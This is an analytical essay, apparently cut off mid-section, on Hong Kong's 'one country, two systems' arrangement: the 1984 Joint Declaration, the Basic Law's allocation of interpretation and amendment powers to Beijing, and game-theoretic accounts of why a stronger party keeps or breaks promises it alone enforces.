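# Hong Kong's "one country, two systems": written autonomy without independent enforcement

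## What Hong Kong was promised

Hong Kong is a city of about seven and a half million people on China's southern coast. Britain ruled it as a colony until 1 July 1997, when it handed the territory to the People's Republic of China. "One country, two systems" describes the terms of that transfer. Hong Kong became part of a socialist state, and China promised to leave the city its capitalist economy, its common law courts and a large measure of self-government for fifty years, until 2047. The promise is set out in two documents. The Joint Declaration is a treaty Britain and China signed in 1984. The Basic Law is a Chinese national statute of 1990 that serves as Hong Kong's constitution.

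### The lease and the talks

Britain acquired Hong Kong in three pieces. China ceded Hong Kong Island in 1842 and the southern tip of the Kowloon peninsula in 1860, both permanently and both after a war with Britain. In 1898 it leased Britain the land to the north, the New Territories, for 99 years. The New Territories made up 92 per cent of the land, according to the White Paper that presented the treaty to Parliament (Her Majesty's Government, 1984). British ministers had concluded that the other 8 per cent could not survive alone, so the end of the lease in 1997 became the deadline for the whole territory. Beijing regarded all three agreements as unequal treaties and did not accept even the two cessions. In 1972 it told a United Nations committee that Hong Kong did not belong on the list of colonies covered by the UN's declaration on independence.

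The deadline first caused trouble over land. The colonial government's leases on individual plots in the New Territories all expired three days before the main lease. It could not grant new leases past 1997, which threatened to deter investors. Hurst's doctoral thesis, *Hong Kong People and the Sino-British Joint Declaration, 1978-1984* (2026), draws on recently declassified files to describe how local businesspeople pressed the Governor, Sir Murray MacLehose, to raise the matter. He did so in Beijing in March 1979 but returned without a solution.

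Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, went to Beijing in September 1982. She held that the old treaties were still valid, and offered to consider China's claim to sovereignty if Britain could go on running the city. The Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, replied that if China had to choose between sovereignty and Hong Kong's prosperity, it would choose sovereignty, according to the British record of the visit reported by CNN (2017). The next day Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, told her that sovereignty was not negotiable.

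Formal talks began in July 1983 and ran to 22 rounds. According to Beijing's account, *The Chinese government resumed exercise of sovereignty over Hong Kong*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the first four rounds made no progress because Britain still wanted to administer the city after 1997. In September 1983 Deng told a visiting former prime minister, Edward Heath, that China would not give up administration in exchange for sovereignty, and that if Britain did not change its position, China might have to announce its own policy alone a year later. Thatcher gave way in October, and from the seventh round on, the negotiators worked from China's plan. China rejected Britain's requests to promise "maximum autonomy" instead of "a high degree of autonomy" and to station no troops in the city. The British White Paper omits both exchanges, but it also states that continued British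 administration "would not be acceptable to China in any form".

### Who was at the table

Hong Kong's people were not a party to the negotiations between Britain and China. The Governor attended every formal round, but as a member of the British delegation. In mid-1984 Chung Sze-yuen led a group of local members of the colony's two councils to Beijing to put the residents' case. According to the *South China Morning Post* article *Benefits of a three-legged stool*, which draws on Chung's memoirs, Deng told them that people had been talking of a "three-legged stool" but that there were only two legs.

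Hurst finds that most residents initially wanted the colony to carry on as it was. The colonial government never put the question to a vote because it feared Beijing's reaction, so residents had no say over whether the transfer to China would happen. But Hurst also argues that the population was less passive than it is usually portrayed, and a few well-placed residents had a good deal of influence over the terms. Chinese officials took the idea of a fifty-year guarantee from the editorials of Louis Cha, a Hong Kong newspaperman. Martin Lee, a local barrister, persuaded them to keep the common law and to let the city have its own final court of appeal, with room for foreign judges.

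In September 1984 the British government published the draft and invited comment, but made clear that nobody could amend it. The colonial government distributed 2.7 million copies. The official *Summary of White Paper on "Arrangements for Testing the Acceptability"* (1984) records 679 submissions from organisations, 1,815 from individuals and 23 opinion surveys, in a population of about five and a half million. An Assessment Office reviewed the response and concluded that most people found the agreement acceptable. Two independent monitors endorsed the finding, adding that the majority accepted chiefly because they thought reunification inevitable and were relieved that the terms were as good as they were. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1984) copied this explanation into a confidential brief. This was weak consent, consistent with Hurst's finding that most of the same people would have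 preferred no transfer at all.

### The terms

The *Joint Declaration* (1984), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, has eight paragraphs and three annexes. The Chinese government declares twelve points of policy toward Hong Kong in the third paragraph and elaborates them in the first annex. The policies and their elaboration were to "remain unchanged for 50 years".

China reserved foreign affairs and defence. It promised Hong Kong executive, legislative and independent judicial power, including the power of final adjudication, so final appeals would be heard in the city instead of London. Local inhabitants would make up the government, and existing laws would stay basically the same. The listed freedoms covered the person, speech, the press, assembly, association, travel, movement, correspondence, strikes, choice of occupation, academic research and religious belief. In the annex,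 China added a right to challenge the government in court and agreed that two United Nations human rights covenants would remain in force as they applied to Hong Kong. Hong Kong's own police would keep order, and Chinese troops stationed there for defence were not to interfere in its internal affairs.

The 1984 treaty's economic promises are its most detailed. Five of the annex's fourteen sections deal with public finance, trade, money, shipping and aviation. Hong Kong would keep its own currency, customs border and free port, capital would move freely, and Beijing would levy no taxes there. The passage on choosing a government is only a few sentences long and less specific. The Chief Executive, who heads the government, would be selected by "election or through consultations held locally" and appointed by Beijing. The legislature would be elected, but the treaty set no rules on who could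 vote or stand.

The treaty's legal form is slightly unusual because the promises are China's declaration of its own policies. The seventh paragraph makes them an obligation to Britain, because in it both governments agree to implement everything in the document. The British government called an agreement of this kind "the highest form of commitment between two sovereign states". The treaty also created a Joint Liaison Group of British and Chinese diplomats to consult on its implementation. The group had no supervisory role over the city's administration, and its work ended on 1 January 2000, with more than 47 of the fifty years remaining.

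### From treaty to Chinese law

A treaty binds states, and in a common law system a resident cannot ordinarily sue to enforce one. China had therefore agreed to write its promises into a statute that the city's courts could apply. A committee of 36 members from the mainland and 23 from Hong Kong began drafting the statute in 1985, and a separate body of 180 Hong Kong residents collected opinions. The first draft appeared in April 1988 and the second in February 1989, each with a round of public consultation, according to the chapter *The Basic Law* in the *Hong Kong Yearbook*.

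The killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 came between the second draft and the final text. The only two drafters from Hong Kong's young democracy movement, Martin Lee and the teachers' union leader Szeto Wah, suspended their work in protest, and in October Beijing expelled them from the committee. In the preface to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Basic Law* (2022), Teresa Cheng, then the city's Secretary for Justice, described the law as a "concerted effort of Hong Kong people from all walks of life". The consultation was long, but the drafting committee had a mainland majority, and about half of its Hong Kong members came from business and industry.

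The National People's Congress, China's national legislature, adopted *The Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (1990) on 4 April 1990, to take effect on the day of the transfer. It repeats most of the treaty's promises, often nearly word for word. Article 5 bars socialism from Hong Kong and preserves the capitalist system and way of life for fifty years. Article 22 forbids departments of the central government to interfere in the affairs the city administers on its own. Article 27 protects speech, the press, assembly and strikes, and Article 35 allows residents to take the executive to court. The Basic Law goes further than the treaty on one point, making universal suffrage the eventual aim for choosing both the Chief Executive and the legislature, but it sets no date.

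Under Article 2, the National People's Congress "authorizes" Hong Kong to exercise a high degree of autonomy. Under that wording, the city's powers are a grant from the national legislature and have no separate source. Deng treated the fifty-year time limit as a minimum. He called it "only a figure of speech" and said the policy could not change in the first fifty years and would not need to change after that.

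The institutions that work under this law are split between the capital and Hong Kong. In the capital, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress acts for the full Congress between its yearly sessions and has the final power to interpret the Basic Law. Its interpretations bind Hong Kong's courts. The Central People's Government, the national executive, appoints Hong Kong's Chief Executive and is responsible for defence. Together, these two bodies are the central authorities, or "Beijing" for short. In Hong Kong, a local committee selects the Chief Executive, who runs the administration. The Legislative Council passes local laws and approves public spending, and the Court of Final Appeal has heard final appeals since 1997. Since 2020, Beijing has also kept an Office for Safeguarding National Security (the Security Office) in the city, which is outside local jurisdiction.

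### Writing a promise and enforcing it

*Entrenched autonomy* is self-government written into a law or treaty so that the stronger party will find it hard to change. Hong Kong's autonomy was entrenched in both an international agreement and a statute that ranks above every local law. *Independent enforcement* is a court, an armed force or an outside guarantor that the stronger party does not control and that can make it keep its promise.

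Negotiators can produce the first with enough patience and good drafting. The second depends on who holds power, and a text does little to alter that. Imagine a tenant with a fifty-year lease whose landlord employs both the judge who reads the lease and the bailiffs who carry out the judgment. The lease is still worth something. Everyone can see what would count as a breach, and a landlord who wants other tenants may care about that. The tenant may well live there undisturbed for decades. But those quiet decades would look the same whether the lease was restraining the landlord or the landlord simply had no use for the room yet. (It can also go the other way: a community with no charter at all may be quite safe if it has a strong ally.)

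Hong Kong's early years under Chinese rule are hard to interpret for this reason. A columnist in the *South China Morning Post*, writing while the city still held its annual vigil for the Tiananmen dead, recalled that before 1997 people had feared democrats would be imprisoned, newspapers shut, and soldiers sent to patrol the streets. None of this had happened, and the columnist gave China credit for restraint. That restraint was Beijing's choice, and the later entries below show it choosing differently.

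- **19 December 1984:** Thatcher and Zhao sign the Joint Declaration in Beijing.
- **4 April 1990:** The National People's Congress adopts the Basic Law.
- **1 July 1997:** Britain hands over Hong Kong, and the fifty years begin.
- **26 June 1999:** The Standing Committee issues its first interpretation of the Basic Law.
- **2003:** After mass protests, Hong Kong's government shelves a national security bill.
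- **2014:** Protesters demand a free choice of candidates for Chief Executive.
- **30 June 2020:** After the mass protests of 2019, Beijing enacts the National Security Law for the city.
- **30 March 2021:** The Standing Committee rewrites the rules for choosing the Chief Executive and the Legislative Council.
- **March 2024:** The Legislative Council passes a security law of its own, the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance.
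- **1 July 2026:** Twenty-nine of the fifty years have passed.

In 1984 the British government told Hong Kong's people that the city would go to China with or without binding terms. Without them, Beijing would have published its own plan. Deng had already outlined much of one to Thatcher in 1982, in which Hong Kong people would govern Hong Kong and its economy and way of life would be left alone. The written promise should therefore be judged by what it changed, for how long, and for whom, compared with an unwritten or one-sided version of the same policy, not with independence or continued British rule.

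## The Basic Law's text: who interprets, amends and commands

Most of the Basic Law's 160 articles describe things Hong Kong does for itself, such as setting its taxes, running its schools and recognising its professions. About ten cover who prevails when the city and the capital disagree. The table lists the powers in those articles, the limit on each, and who could enforce that limit. The National People's Congress appears often in the last column because China's constitution allows it to annul its own Standing Committee's decisions, as the Hong Kong barrister Pui-yin Lo (2025) notes in *Constitutional Additives in China's Hong Kong*.

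| Power | Holder | Written limit | Who can enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final interpretation (Article 158) | Standing Committee | It must first consult an advisory committee; earlier judgments stand | National People's Congress |
| Amendment (Article 159) | National People's Congress | No amendment may contradict China's "established basic policies" on Hong Kong | National People's Congress |
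| Adding national laws (Article 18 and Annex III) | Standing Committee | Only defence, foreign affairs and other matters outside the city's autonomy | National People's Congress |
| Applying national laws in an emergency (Article 18) | Standing Committee declares it; Central People's Government gives the order | War, or turmoil that endangers national unity or security and is beyond local control | National People's Congress |
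| Returning local laws (Article 17) | Standing Committee | Only laws that breach the articles on central powers or on relations with Beijing | National People's Congress |
| Stationing troops (Article 14) | Central People's Government | Troops must obey local law and stay out of local affairs | Beijing, which commands them |
| Appointing the Chief Executive and principal officials (Articles 15 and 45) | Central People's Government | Hong Kong first selects the Chief Executive, who nominates the officials | No one outside Beijing |
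| Certifying facts about acts of state (Article 19) | Chief Executive, on a document from Beijing | Only "acts of state such as defence and foreign affairs" | Hong Kong's courts, unless the Standing Committee interprets the phrase |
| Changing the economic system (Article 5) | National People's Congress | Capitalism and the existing way of life stay for 50 years | National People's Congress; Hong Kong's courts, against the local government only |

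Hong Kong's courts appear in only two rows of the table. They can enforce the Basic Law against the city's own government. Under Article 11, no local law may contradict the Basic Law, but there is no matching rule for laws made in Beijing.

### Interpretation

In common law countries, judges interpret a law while deciding a case. In China, the Standing Committee can settle the meaning of national laws without a case before it. Johannes Chan, a former law dean at the University of Hong Kong, gives two reasons in *Hong Kong's Constitutional Journey*. In socialist theory, the power to interpret a law follows from the power to make it. China also needed consistency after the Cultural Revolution, when it was rebuilding its legal system and the quality of judges varied widely by region. The full Congress, with about 3,000 members, is too large and meets too rarely for this work, so it falls to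 the Standing Committee, which has about 180. Chan adds that an interpretation can supplement a law as well as explain it, which in practice can amount to amending it.

Article 158 combines this system with a common law one. It gives the Standing Committee the power to interpret the whole Basic Law. The Standing Committee authorises Hong Kong's courts to interpret "on their own", when deciding cases, the articles that fall within the city's autonomy. The courts may interpret the other articles too, but before giving a judgment that cannot be appealed, they must ask the Standing Committee to interpret any article that concerns Beijing's responsibilities or its relationship with Hong Kong, if the meaning of that article will affect the result. The Court of Final Appeal sends the request and must follow the Standing Committee's interpretation, which does not affect judgments already given.

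If a resident sues the police for searching a flat, the courts can interpret the article that protects homes without asking anyone. But if a case depends on the powers of the Chinese garrison, the Court of Final Appeal must ask Beijing what the article on defence means before deciding the case itself.

The wording does not settle who decides whether an article is a local matter, or whether the Standing Committee may interpret an article when no court has asked. Hong Kong's Department of Justice describes the Standing Committee's power to interpret as "plenary" in the Basic Law Bulletin's *The Role of the National People's Congress under the Basic Law* (2025), meaning that it covers every article and that the Committee can use it on its own initiative. The Court of Final Appeal accepted this reading in 1999.

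The wording supports the government's position. The opening sentence of Article 158 has no exceptions, and someone who authorises another person to use a power normally keeps it. The Chinese text, which prevails if the two versions differ, has the same structure. HKU Libraries' *Textual History* prints the two side by side. The best counterargument is that "on their own" means little if the Standing Committee can step in whenever it likes.

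Tam Yiu-chung, a pro-Beijing politician who helped draft the Basic Law, knew at the time that two of its articles could clash, according to the South China Morning Post. Article 2 gives Hong Kong's courts the final say on cases, while Article 158 gives Beijing the final say on the law. The Basic Law Bulletin answers that the Standing Committee never hears evidence or decides a case. That is accurate, and it protects people who have already won, but the next person with the same claim will lose if the Standing Committee has since given the article a different meaning. The Department of Justice presents the low number of interpretations, five since 1997, as evidence of restraint, though only one of them answered a question from a court.

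### What the drafters rejected

Hong Kong residents and some drafters proposed several other arrangements, and the Hong Kong Department of Justice reproduces many of them in its drafting record. In April 1986 one suggestion from Hong Kong was to divide the law in two, so that the city would interpret and amend the parts about its internal affairs, while the city and Beijing would jointly control the parts about their relationship. By August the group working on central-local relations had generally agreed that Beijing should have the final power to interpret and amend the law, because the National People's Congress would pass it.

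Drafters considered a joint constitutional court sitting in Hong Kong but rejected it because the Basic Law was to be a national law, and China's constitution gives the Standing Committee the power to interpret national laws. The final text also left out two other proposals. One would have stopped the Standing Committee from interpreting an article once a lawsuit involving it had begun. The other would have stated clearly whether Hong Kong's courts could decide which articles they had to refer to the committee.

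In 1987 some drafters pushed in the opposite direction. They pointed out that the judgments of Hong Kong's highest court would be final, so nobody could correct a mistake about defence or foreign affairs, and the country might suffer "great damage". The duty to refer such questions before judgment responds to this worry.

Mainland drafters who visited Hong Kong in June 1988 defended the plan by comparing it to the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. National courts in the Community decided cases but had to refer questions about Community law to the Community's own court and follow its answer. The procedure is similar, but the Community's court was a judicial body with judges from the member states, while the Standing Committee is a political body that belongs to one side of the relationship it is interpreting.

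The visitors also offered reassurance, saying that the Standing Committee had rarely interpreted China's own constitution in forty years and would have even less occasion to interpret the Basic Law. They said it would not interfere in matters within the city's autonomy. It also would not interpret the law "according to its wishes", they said, because that would really be amending it. Critics of the Standing Committee later made a similar argument about interpretation and amendment. Article 158 contains none of these assurances.

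### The Basic Law Committee

The Standing Committee must consult the Basic Law Committee. The National People's Congress' *Hong Kong > Basic Law Committee* (1990), a decision adopted on the same day as the Basic Law, sets the committee's membership at twelve, six from the mainland and six from Hong Kong, and requires that some of the twelve be lawyers. The Standing Committee appoints all twelve for five-year terms. The Chief Executive, the president of the Legislative Council and the Chief Justice jointly nominate the Hong Kong members, who must be Chinese citizens with no right to live in a foreign country.

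The committee can only study questions about four articles, on local laws, national laws, interpretation and amendment, and submit its views to the Standing Committee, which is free to ignore even a unanimous opinion. During the drafting, some people in Hong Kong wanted the committee itself to interpret the Basic Law and rule on whether local laws complied with it. One drafter made the more modest proposal that the Standing Committee keep the power but have to accept the committee's opinion. The mainland drafters objected that this would turn the committee into an "organ of power" and the National People's Congress into something less than one, according to the Hong Kong Department of Justice.

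### Amendment

Only the National People's Congress can amend the Basic Law. Its Standing Committee, the State Council (the Central People's Government) and Hong Kong can propose amendments. A proposal from Hong Kong needs the consent of the Chief Executive, two-thirds of the Legislative Council and two-thirds of the city's deputies to the Congress. The two Beijing bodies can propose amendments without consent from anyone in Hong Kong. The Basic Law Committee gives its views on every proposal.

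Article 159 also forbids any amendment that contradicts China's established basic policies on Hong Kong. The preamble connects those policies to the Joint Declaration, so the ban has substance. A draft from November 1986 was stricter and barred any amendment to the basic principles in the law's first chapter. The drafters' note listed them: a high degree of autonomy, independent courts with the power of final adjudication, the capitalist system, the way of life, and laws that stayed basically the same, all for fifty years after 1997. Both versions have the same weakness, because the Congress that passes an amendment also judges whether it is allowed, and the Standing Committee interprets "basic policies" if the meaning is disputed.

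The text contained one strong local veto, but it was in the annexes. After 2007, any change to how the Chief Executive or the Legislative Council was chosen needed the support of two-thirds of the council's members and the Chief Executive's consent. Ji Pengfei, who chaired the drafting committee, said in an explanation the National People's Congress published with the Basic Law that the election rules were in annexes so that they would be easier to revise.

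In March 2021 the Standing Committee, acting on a decision of the full Congress, replaced both annexes and gave itself the power to change them in future. It now has to seek opinions in Hong Kong but no longer needs a vote there. Lo finds it astonishing that Beijing bypassed Article 159, since it could probably have met that article's requirements without much difficulty. The Department of Justice can still write that the Congress has never amended the Basic Law. In mainland law, a "decision" of the Congress or its Standing Committee has the same force as a statute, so the formal amendment procedure is only one way to change the city's constitution.

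### National laws and emergencies

Under Article 18, mainland laws apply in Hong Kong only if they are listed in Annex III. The Standing Committee can add to the list after consulting the Basic Law Committee and the city's government. The original list had six items, on subjects such as the national day, nationality and the territorial sea. It had twelve by the end of 2005, including a law on the garrison, and now has fourteen. Hong Kong can apply a listed law either by passing its own version or by promulgating the national text.

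The listed laws must concern defence, foreign affairs or "other matters outside the limits of the autonomy" of the city. The last phrase matters most, because the Standing Committee decides what is outside those limits. The National Security Law, which the committee added to the list in 2020, is hard to classify. National security is normally a central government's responsibility, but Article 23 required Hong Kong to pass laws against treason, secession, sedition and subversion "on its own", which suggests that the drafters put at least part of the subject inside the city's autonomy.

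Under a separate emergency clause, the Standing Committee can declare a state of war, or an emergency because of turmoil in Hong Kong. The Central People's Government may then order "the relevant national laws" into force. The final text is narrower than the 1989 draft, since turmoil now has to endanger national unity or security as well as be beyond the local government's control. However, the Standing Committee decides whether both conditions hold, it has no duty to consult anyone in Hong Kong, and the clause sets no time limit. Beijing did not use the clause during the 2019 unrest.

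Beijing can also invalidate local laws. The Legislative Council's laws take effect without Beijing's approval, but Hong Kong must report them to the Standing Committee. Under Article 17, the Standing Committee may return a law that breaches the articles on central powers or on the city's relationship with Beijing, which immediately invalidates it. The Standing Committee cannot amend the law, and it cannot use Article 17 to return a law that breaches only other articles, such as those on free speech or property.

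### Appointments, troops and acts of state

Under Article 45, as in the treaty, Hong Kong selects a Chief Executive and Beijing makes the appointment. The Basic Law does not specify whether Beijing may refuse to appoint the person selected, and it has no procedure for a refusal. Beijing also appoints the principal officials, including the Commissioner of Police, from the Chief Executive's nominations.

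The Chief Executive is accountable both to Hong Kong and to the Central People's Government, and must carry out Beijing's directives on matters the Basic Law covers. The Legislative Council can impeach a Chief Executive by a two-thirds vote after an investigation led by the Chief Justice, but it must report the vote to Beijing, which decides whether to remove the Chief Executive. Even under universal suffrage, a "broadly representative" committee would nominate the candidates, and Beijing would keep the power of appointment.

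Article 14 carries over the treaty's rule that the garrison may not interfere in local affairs. Soldiers must obey Hong Kong's laws as well as national ones, and Beijing pays for the garrison. The Hong Kong government may ask for the troops' help with public order or after a disaster. The requirement that the request come from Hong Kong is a safeguard on paper, but Beijing appoints the head of the government that makes the request.

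Article 19 gives the courts independent judicial power but excludes "acts of state such as defence and foreign affairs" from their jurisdiction. Acts of state are decisions that a government takes as a sovereign, such as recognising another country. The words "such as" leave the category open. Ji argued that colonial courts had never had jurisdiction over acts of state either, so nothing was changing. If a question of fact about such an act arises in a case, the court must obtain a binding certificate from the Chief Executive, who must first obtain a document from Beijing. Article 19 was the only article that failed to win a two-thirds majority when the drafters voted in January 1989. They passed a revised version in February 1990.

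### Delegated power or limited power

Under the first of two competing readings, Hong Kong's autonomy is power that a unitary state has delegated to one of its regions. The State Council set out this position in a 2014 White Paper, claiming "comprehensive jurisdiction" over the city ("overall jurisdiction" in Lo's translation). It wrote that the two systems derive from the one country and are subordinate to it, and that "patriots" must form the mainstay of the city's government. Lo criticizes what Beijing has done since, but accepts that none of these claims was new and traces them to Deng.

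The wording gives this reading considerable support. In Article 2, the National People's Congress "authorizes" Hong Kong to exercise autonomy. Article 12 defines the city as a "local administrative region" directly under the central government. Article 20 allows Beijing to grant it further powers, which implies that it has no unlisted powers of its own.

Under the rival reading, the Basic Law limits Beijing as well as granting autonomy to Hong Kong. According to Lo, Yash Ghai, who wrote a standard work on the law, argued that autonomy could be secure only under this reading. The Standing Committee would have to confine itself to explaining what the words mean, as a common law court does, and could not use interpretation to make the amendment procedure pointless. Chan has the same worry about the courts, arguing that interpretation by a political body puts judicial independence in doubt because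 there is no clear boundary between the two systems and no mechanism for settling conflicts between them.

The text also supports this reading, because it sets limits that would be pointless if Beijing could do anything it liked. National laws in Annex III "shall be confined to" certain subjects. The Standing Committee "shall not amend" the local laws it returns. The city's systems "shall be based on the provisions of this Law", and no amendment may contradict the basic policies.

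The two readings can both be right about different parts of the text. Hong Kong's power came from Beijing, and Beijing attached conditions to its own later conduct. The delegated reading explains the source of the power well but the conditions badly. The other reading's weakness is enforcement. *Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macau* (2019) offers what it calls a simple solution, in which the Standing Committee "only has to" treat the Basic Law seriously as a constraint on its interpretations. That would work, but it relies on the self-restraint that was in question. Lo makes a related criticism, arguing that Hong Kong's constitutional lawyers concentrated on the separate systems and paid too little attention to the centralised state around them.

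A careful reader in 1990 could have worked out from the text that Beijing may override the city's highest court on the meaning of the law, add national laws and decline to appoint a Chief Executive, but not how often it would use these powers. Beijing has issued five interpretations in three decades, and fifty would have been equally consistent with the wording of Article 158.

### Fifty years

Under Article 5, "the previous capitalist system and way of life shall remain unchanged for 50 years". This is narrower than the treaty, which applies the fifty years to all of China's stated policies on the city, including those on the courts and the elected legislature. Article 5 mentions neither, although "way of life" could be read broadly.

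Scholars disagree about what happens when the period ends on 30 June 2047. *The Question of 2047* (2020) describes some who think the whole arrangement expires on that date and others who think it can continue without a time limit. The article sorts the possible meanings of the phrase into an international promise, a political commitment and a constitutional obligation. China would owe an international promise to Britain, a political commitment would last as long as the leadership wanted it to, and a constitutional obligation would bind the Congress under China's own law. The article favours protecting "one country, two systems" from amendment in 2047 and continuing it afterwards. Xi Jinping, China's leader, said in 2022 that the policy would continue in the long run.

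The Basic Law has no clause that ends or renews it in 2047, so it stays in force unless the Congress amends or replaces it. In any vote to do so, before or after that date, Hong Kong's deputies will be a small minority of the roughly 3,000 voting.

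## Theory: when a stronger party keeps its promise

Under the Basic Law, Beijing itself enforces nearly every limit on its own power, yet for about two decades after 1997 it left most of Hong Kong's autonomy alone. Economists and political scientists have long studied such promises, usually in cases where a king wants to borrow money or a majority offers terms to a minority. Their work explains why a government might keep a promise that nobody can make it keep, and what changes would lead it to stop.

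### The commitment problem

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation, defines commitment problems as the inability to make credible threats or promises. A *credible commitment* is a promise that the party making it will still find worthwhile, or be forced, to keep later. Commitment problems can arise without bad faith. Deng may have meant everything he said in 1984, but the negotiators all knew that his successors would decide whether to keep his promise, in conditions he could not foresee. A shopper who pays in advance faces the same problem, but card companies and consumer law mostly solve it because they have power over the shop, and nobody has that kind of power over a large sovereign state.

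In *Federalist No. 48*, published in 1788, James Madison asked whether it was enough to define the boundaries between the legislature, executive and courts precisely and trust to "parchment barriers". Several American states already had constitutions that divided power this way, and Pennsylvania's experience suggested that it was not enough. An official council reviewed the state's record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had repeatedly ignored the constitution, for example by passing laws without first printing them for the public and by changing judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed. In Virginia, the judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, which made it hard for them to resist it. Madison concluded that the weaker branches needed a stronger defence than a text, and in a later essay he proposed giving each branch the means and the motive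 to resist the others. Hong Kong never had anything comparable, since no institution in the city can block a decision made in Beijing.

The best-known modern study, North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), examines what changed in England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced one king with another on its own terms. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend them money, repaid it late or not at all, and dismissed judges who got in the way. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and Parliament included many of the people who lent to the government. Lenders responded by lending more, and the government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. *Constitutions and Commitment* attributes this to institutions that made the government's promise to respect property credible. The article also argues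 that a rule the sovereign can easily revise has different effects from an identical rule that it cannot. This point, which PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* reproduces, applies directly to Hong Kong.

Historians have disputed the English case. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), Cox reports that critics argue the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the protection of property improved sharply afterwards. Cox defends the watershed but credits different reforms. Stasavage, in a paper on credible commitment, accepts that giving more actors a veto makes promises more credible on average, but finds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Some governments with only one veto holder have been believed anyway. So Beijing's promise could have been credible in 1997 despite its monopoly over the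 Basic Law, if Beijing had a strong enough interest in keeping it.

James Fearon, a political scientist, showed in the 1990s why shifting power makes the problem worse. In a new state, the majority may offer the minority fair terms while the government is still weak. Once the government has built up its army and police, the majority can impose harsher terms, and it cannot bind itself in advance not to. A minority that expects this may fight early, even though both groups would be better off if the original bargain held. Hong Kong could not fight, but the rest of the argument applies. The city's bargaining position was strongest before the transfer, while Britain still governed it and China wanted an orderly handover. Afterwards Beijing had the troops, the power of appointment and a fast-growing economy. The closest equivalent to fighting early was emigration, and many residents left before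 1997.

### Citizens who can agree on a breach

Barry Weingast returned to the subject in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), this time looking at citizens. In the paper's simplest model, a ruler faces two groups and can rob one of them, perhaps sharing some of the proceeds with the other. Resistance succeeds only if both groups resist, and a group that resists alone ends up worse off, so each needs to believe that the other will join in. If the groups disagree about what counts as a violation, the ruler can go on robbing one of them indefinitely. Although the text of a constitution enforces nothing, it can help by giving everyone the same public list of things the ruler must not do, so that people know when to resist and can expect others to resist too.

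A written promise can help people coordinate resistance even when no court enforces it, and Hong Kong's residents used theirs this way. In *The High Court of the People*, Ip (2014) describes coordinated mass resistance based on shared constitutional understandings, which is rare under authoritarian governments. To coordinate, people also need someone credible to announce a breach. The Basic Law Committee, with its six Hong Kong members, might have done this. But it failed to give people common expectations about what the Basic Law meant, which Ip, in *Prototype Constitutional Supervision in China* (2015), attributes partly to the tight secrecy of its proceedings.

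The model fits Hong Kong badly in one respect. Weingast's two groups can bring down the ruler if they act together. Hong Kong's residents are about 0.5 per cent of China's population, and Beijing does not depend on them for taxes or soldiers. They could make a breach damaging for Beijing, but they could not remove the government unless people on the mainland joined them.

Daryl Levinson, an American legal scholar, raised a more general difficulty in *Parchment and Politics* (2011). If a ruler can ignore a written bill of rights, it is unclear why the written provisions that create a court or a parliament should restrain him any better. Levinson answers that constitutions bind when powerful people have reasons to go along with them: they need common rules to coordinate, they care about their reputations, or they have built careers and businesses around the existing arrangements. On this view,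 a court provides independent enforcement only as long as someone with power has a reason to obey it.

### A worked example

A small repeated game shows how these reasons can add up. Each year Beijing decides whether to keep its promise to Hong Kong or override it. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real quantities.

Keeping the promise earns Beijing *b* a year, which stands for everything it gains from an autonomous Hong Kong, such as access to foreign capital and a good reputation. Overriding it earns *g* in the first year, mainly from removing opponents and securing control, and *a* in every later year. Beijing values each year's benefits at 0.9 times those of the year before. An endless stream of *b* is then worth b + 0.9b + 0.81b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − 0.9), or ten times *b*. Keeping the promise pays if:

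b/(1 − 0.9) ≥ g + 0.9a/(1 − 0.9)

With b = 10, g = 30 and a = 6, keeping the promise is worth 100 and overriding it is worth 30 + 54 = 84. The table changes the numbers one or two at a time.

| Situation | Value of keeping | Value of overriding | Better choice for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (b = 10, g = 30, a = 6) | 100 | 84 | Keep |
| The city becomes less valuable (b = 8) | 80 | 84 | Override |
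| A perceived threat raises the gain from control (g = 47) | 100 | 101 | Override |
| Life after an override becomes easier (a = 8) | 100 | 102 | Override |
| b = 8, with an outside penalty worth 10 | 80 | 74 | Keep |
| b = 8 and g = 47, with the same penalty | 80 | 91 | Override |

Beijing's goodwill is the same in every row. A promise can hold for decades and then fail because one number moved slightly.

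The condition can also be written as *b* ≥ 0.1*g* + 0.9*a*. At the starting point the right-hand side is 8.4, so the promise survives a fall in *b* from 10 to 9 but not to 8. The gain *g* counts for a tenth of its size, because Beijing enjoys it once, while *a* counts for nine-tenths. If Beijing comes to believe that banks and investors will stay after an override, *a* rises, and this weakens the promise more than a threat that raises *g* by the same amount. A less patient government, one that valued next year at less than about 0.83 of this year, would override even at the starting point.

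An outside penalty deters Beijing only if Beijing expects it. When *b* has fallen to 8 and Beijing thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 4, which makes the two choices equal at 80, and if Beijing thinks the chance is any lower, it overrides.

The game so far has no final year, but the Basic Law's guarantee runs to 2047. In the last year of a fixed term, Beijing would compare 10 with 30 and override. Investors who expected this would leave a year or two earlier, *b* would fall in those years, and Beijing would then have less reason to wait. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Applied to each earlier year in turn, it implies that the promise would fail from the start. People seldom reason through that many steps, but the logic still gives Beijing a practical motive for saying, as Deng and Xi both did, that the policy need not end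 after fifty years.

*Refundable Deposits* (2026) proves that deposits can restore cooperation in a game with a fixed end. Each player puts down a stake and loses it after breaking the agreement. The refund grows over time, which gives players the incentive to cooperate that future years would provide in an endless game. If the main danger is that a player will pull out early, the players should pay in most of the money at the beginning. The proof assumes an intermediary that can commit to the refund rule, so the need for commitment shifts to the intermediary, as the paper acknowledges. The Joint Declaration has no deposit, and a workable one would have needed a holder that China accepted in 1984 and could not pressure later.

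### What Hong Kong was worth to Beijing

People most often cite the sizes of the two economies as evidence that *b* fell. The figures below are rounded from the World Bank's series in current US dollars.

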